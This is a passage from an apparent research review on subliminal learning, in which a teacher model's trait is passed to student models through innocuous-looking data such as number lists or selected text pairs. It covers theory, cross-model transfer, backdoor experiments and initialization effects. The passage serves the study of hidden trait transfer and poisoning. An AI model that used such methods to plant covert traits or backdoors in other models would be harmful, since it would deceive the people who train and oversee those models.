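The number lists fit the same scheme. When the teacher writes replies under the system prompt, the average of the left-hand side over those replies is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative, so the teacher's replies point toward its trait on average. Whether a different student learns the trait from them depends on whether its vectors $\psi$ resemble the teacher's. Lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026) list two assumptions of the theory, this resemblance and that fine-tuning mainly changes $\phi(\varnothing)$ and leaves $\psi$ alone.

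The assumption seems good enough for ordinary text. Aden-Ali and colleagues report transfer between model families. In one demonstration, a student trained on selected pairs containing no Spanish replied in Spanish. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a one-billion-parameter OLMo model to select the data, then trained that model and four unrelated ones on it. Training on the selected data strengthened the intended trait compared with training on random pairs. Tang and colleagues also cite *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which found transfer between different models.

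The assumption may hold less well for numbers. Blank and colleagues extracted steering vectors for the same traits from an OLMo model and a Qwen model. Each vector usually helped its own model predict the replies that model had written with the trait, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. Two models trained on similar text probably make more similar predictions about which sentences go together than about which number someone who loves owls would write next.

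The theory also treats the effect of a data set as the sum of the effects of its examples. The backdoor experiments of Muhamed and colleagues showed that a sum can't fully account for the effect, although it may be a better approximation for thousands of weak examples than for a handful of strong ones.

### Could these be shared non-robust features?

The feature explanation of evasion might seem to cover these results too, because different models also learn similar relations between words and similar vectors $\psi$. *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025) already describes the effect in terms of features. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features overlap, and those for certain numbers may overlap with those for liking an animal. In two toy models, suppressing the overlap also suppressed subliminal learning.

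The definition of a non-robust feature doesn't fit this case, however. Such a feature has to be predictive in ordinary data, but a list of three-digit numbers doesn't predict a fondness for owls in ordinary text. The definition also involves perturbing the input, and nobody perturbs the question about the student's favorite animal. Without these two requirements, any pattern from which two models learn the same thing would be a shared feature. The explanation would then predict nothing, because every successful transfer would count as evidence of a shared feature and every failure as evidence that one was missing.

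The stretched definition would also blur a difference between two similar-looking experiments. In the relabeled adversarial examples of Ilyas and colleagues, the training data contained both the patterns and the classes they belong to. In the digit experiment, the noise images contain no information about digits, and nothing in the training data shows which output stands for a seven. The student can learn which output that is only through the output layer it shares with the teacher, so any shared feature here lies in the initialization, not in the data.

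The feature account may still partly explain transfer that survives a new initialization, as with selected text, since models trained on similar text do seem to learn similar relations. If it explained transfer in general, though, the starting parameters should hardly matter. But among Pythia models trained on the same texts in the same order, a different initialization cut the successful students' median gain from 35.3 points to 1.9.
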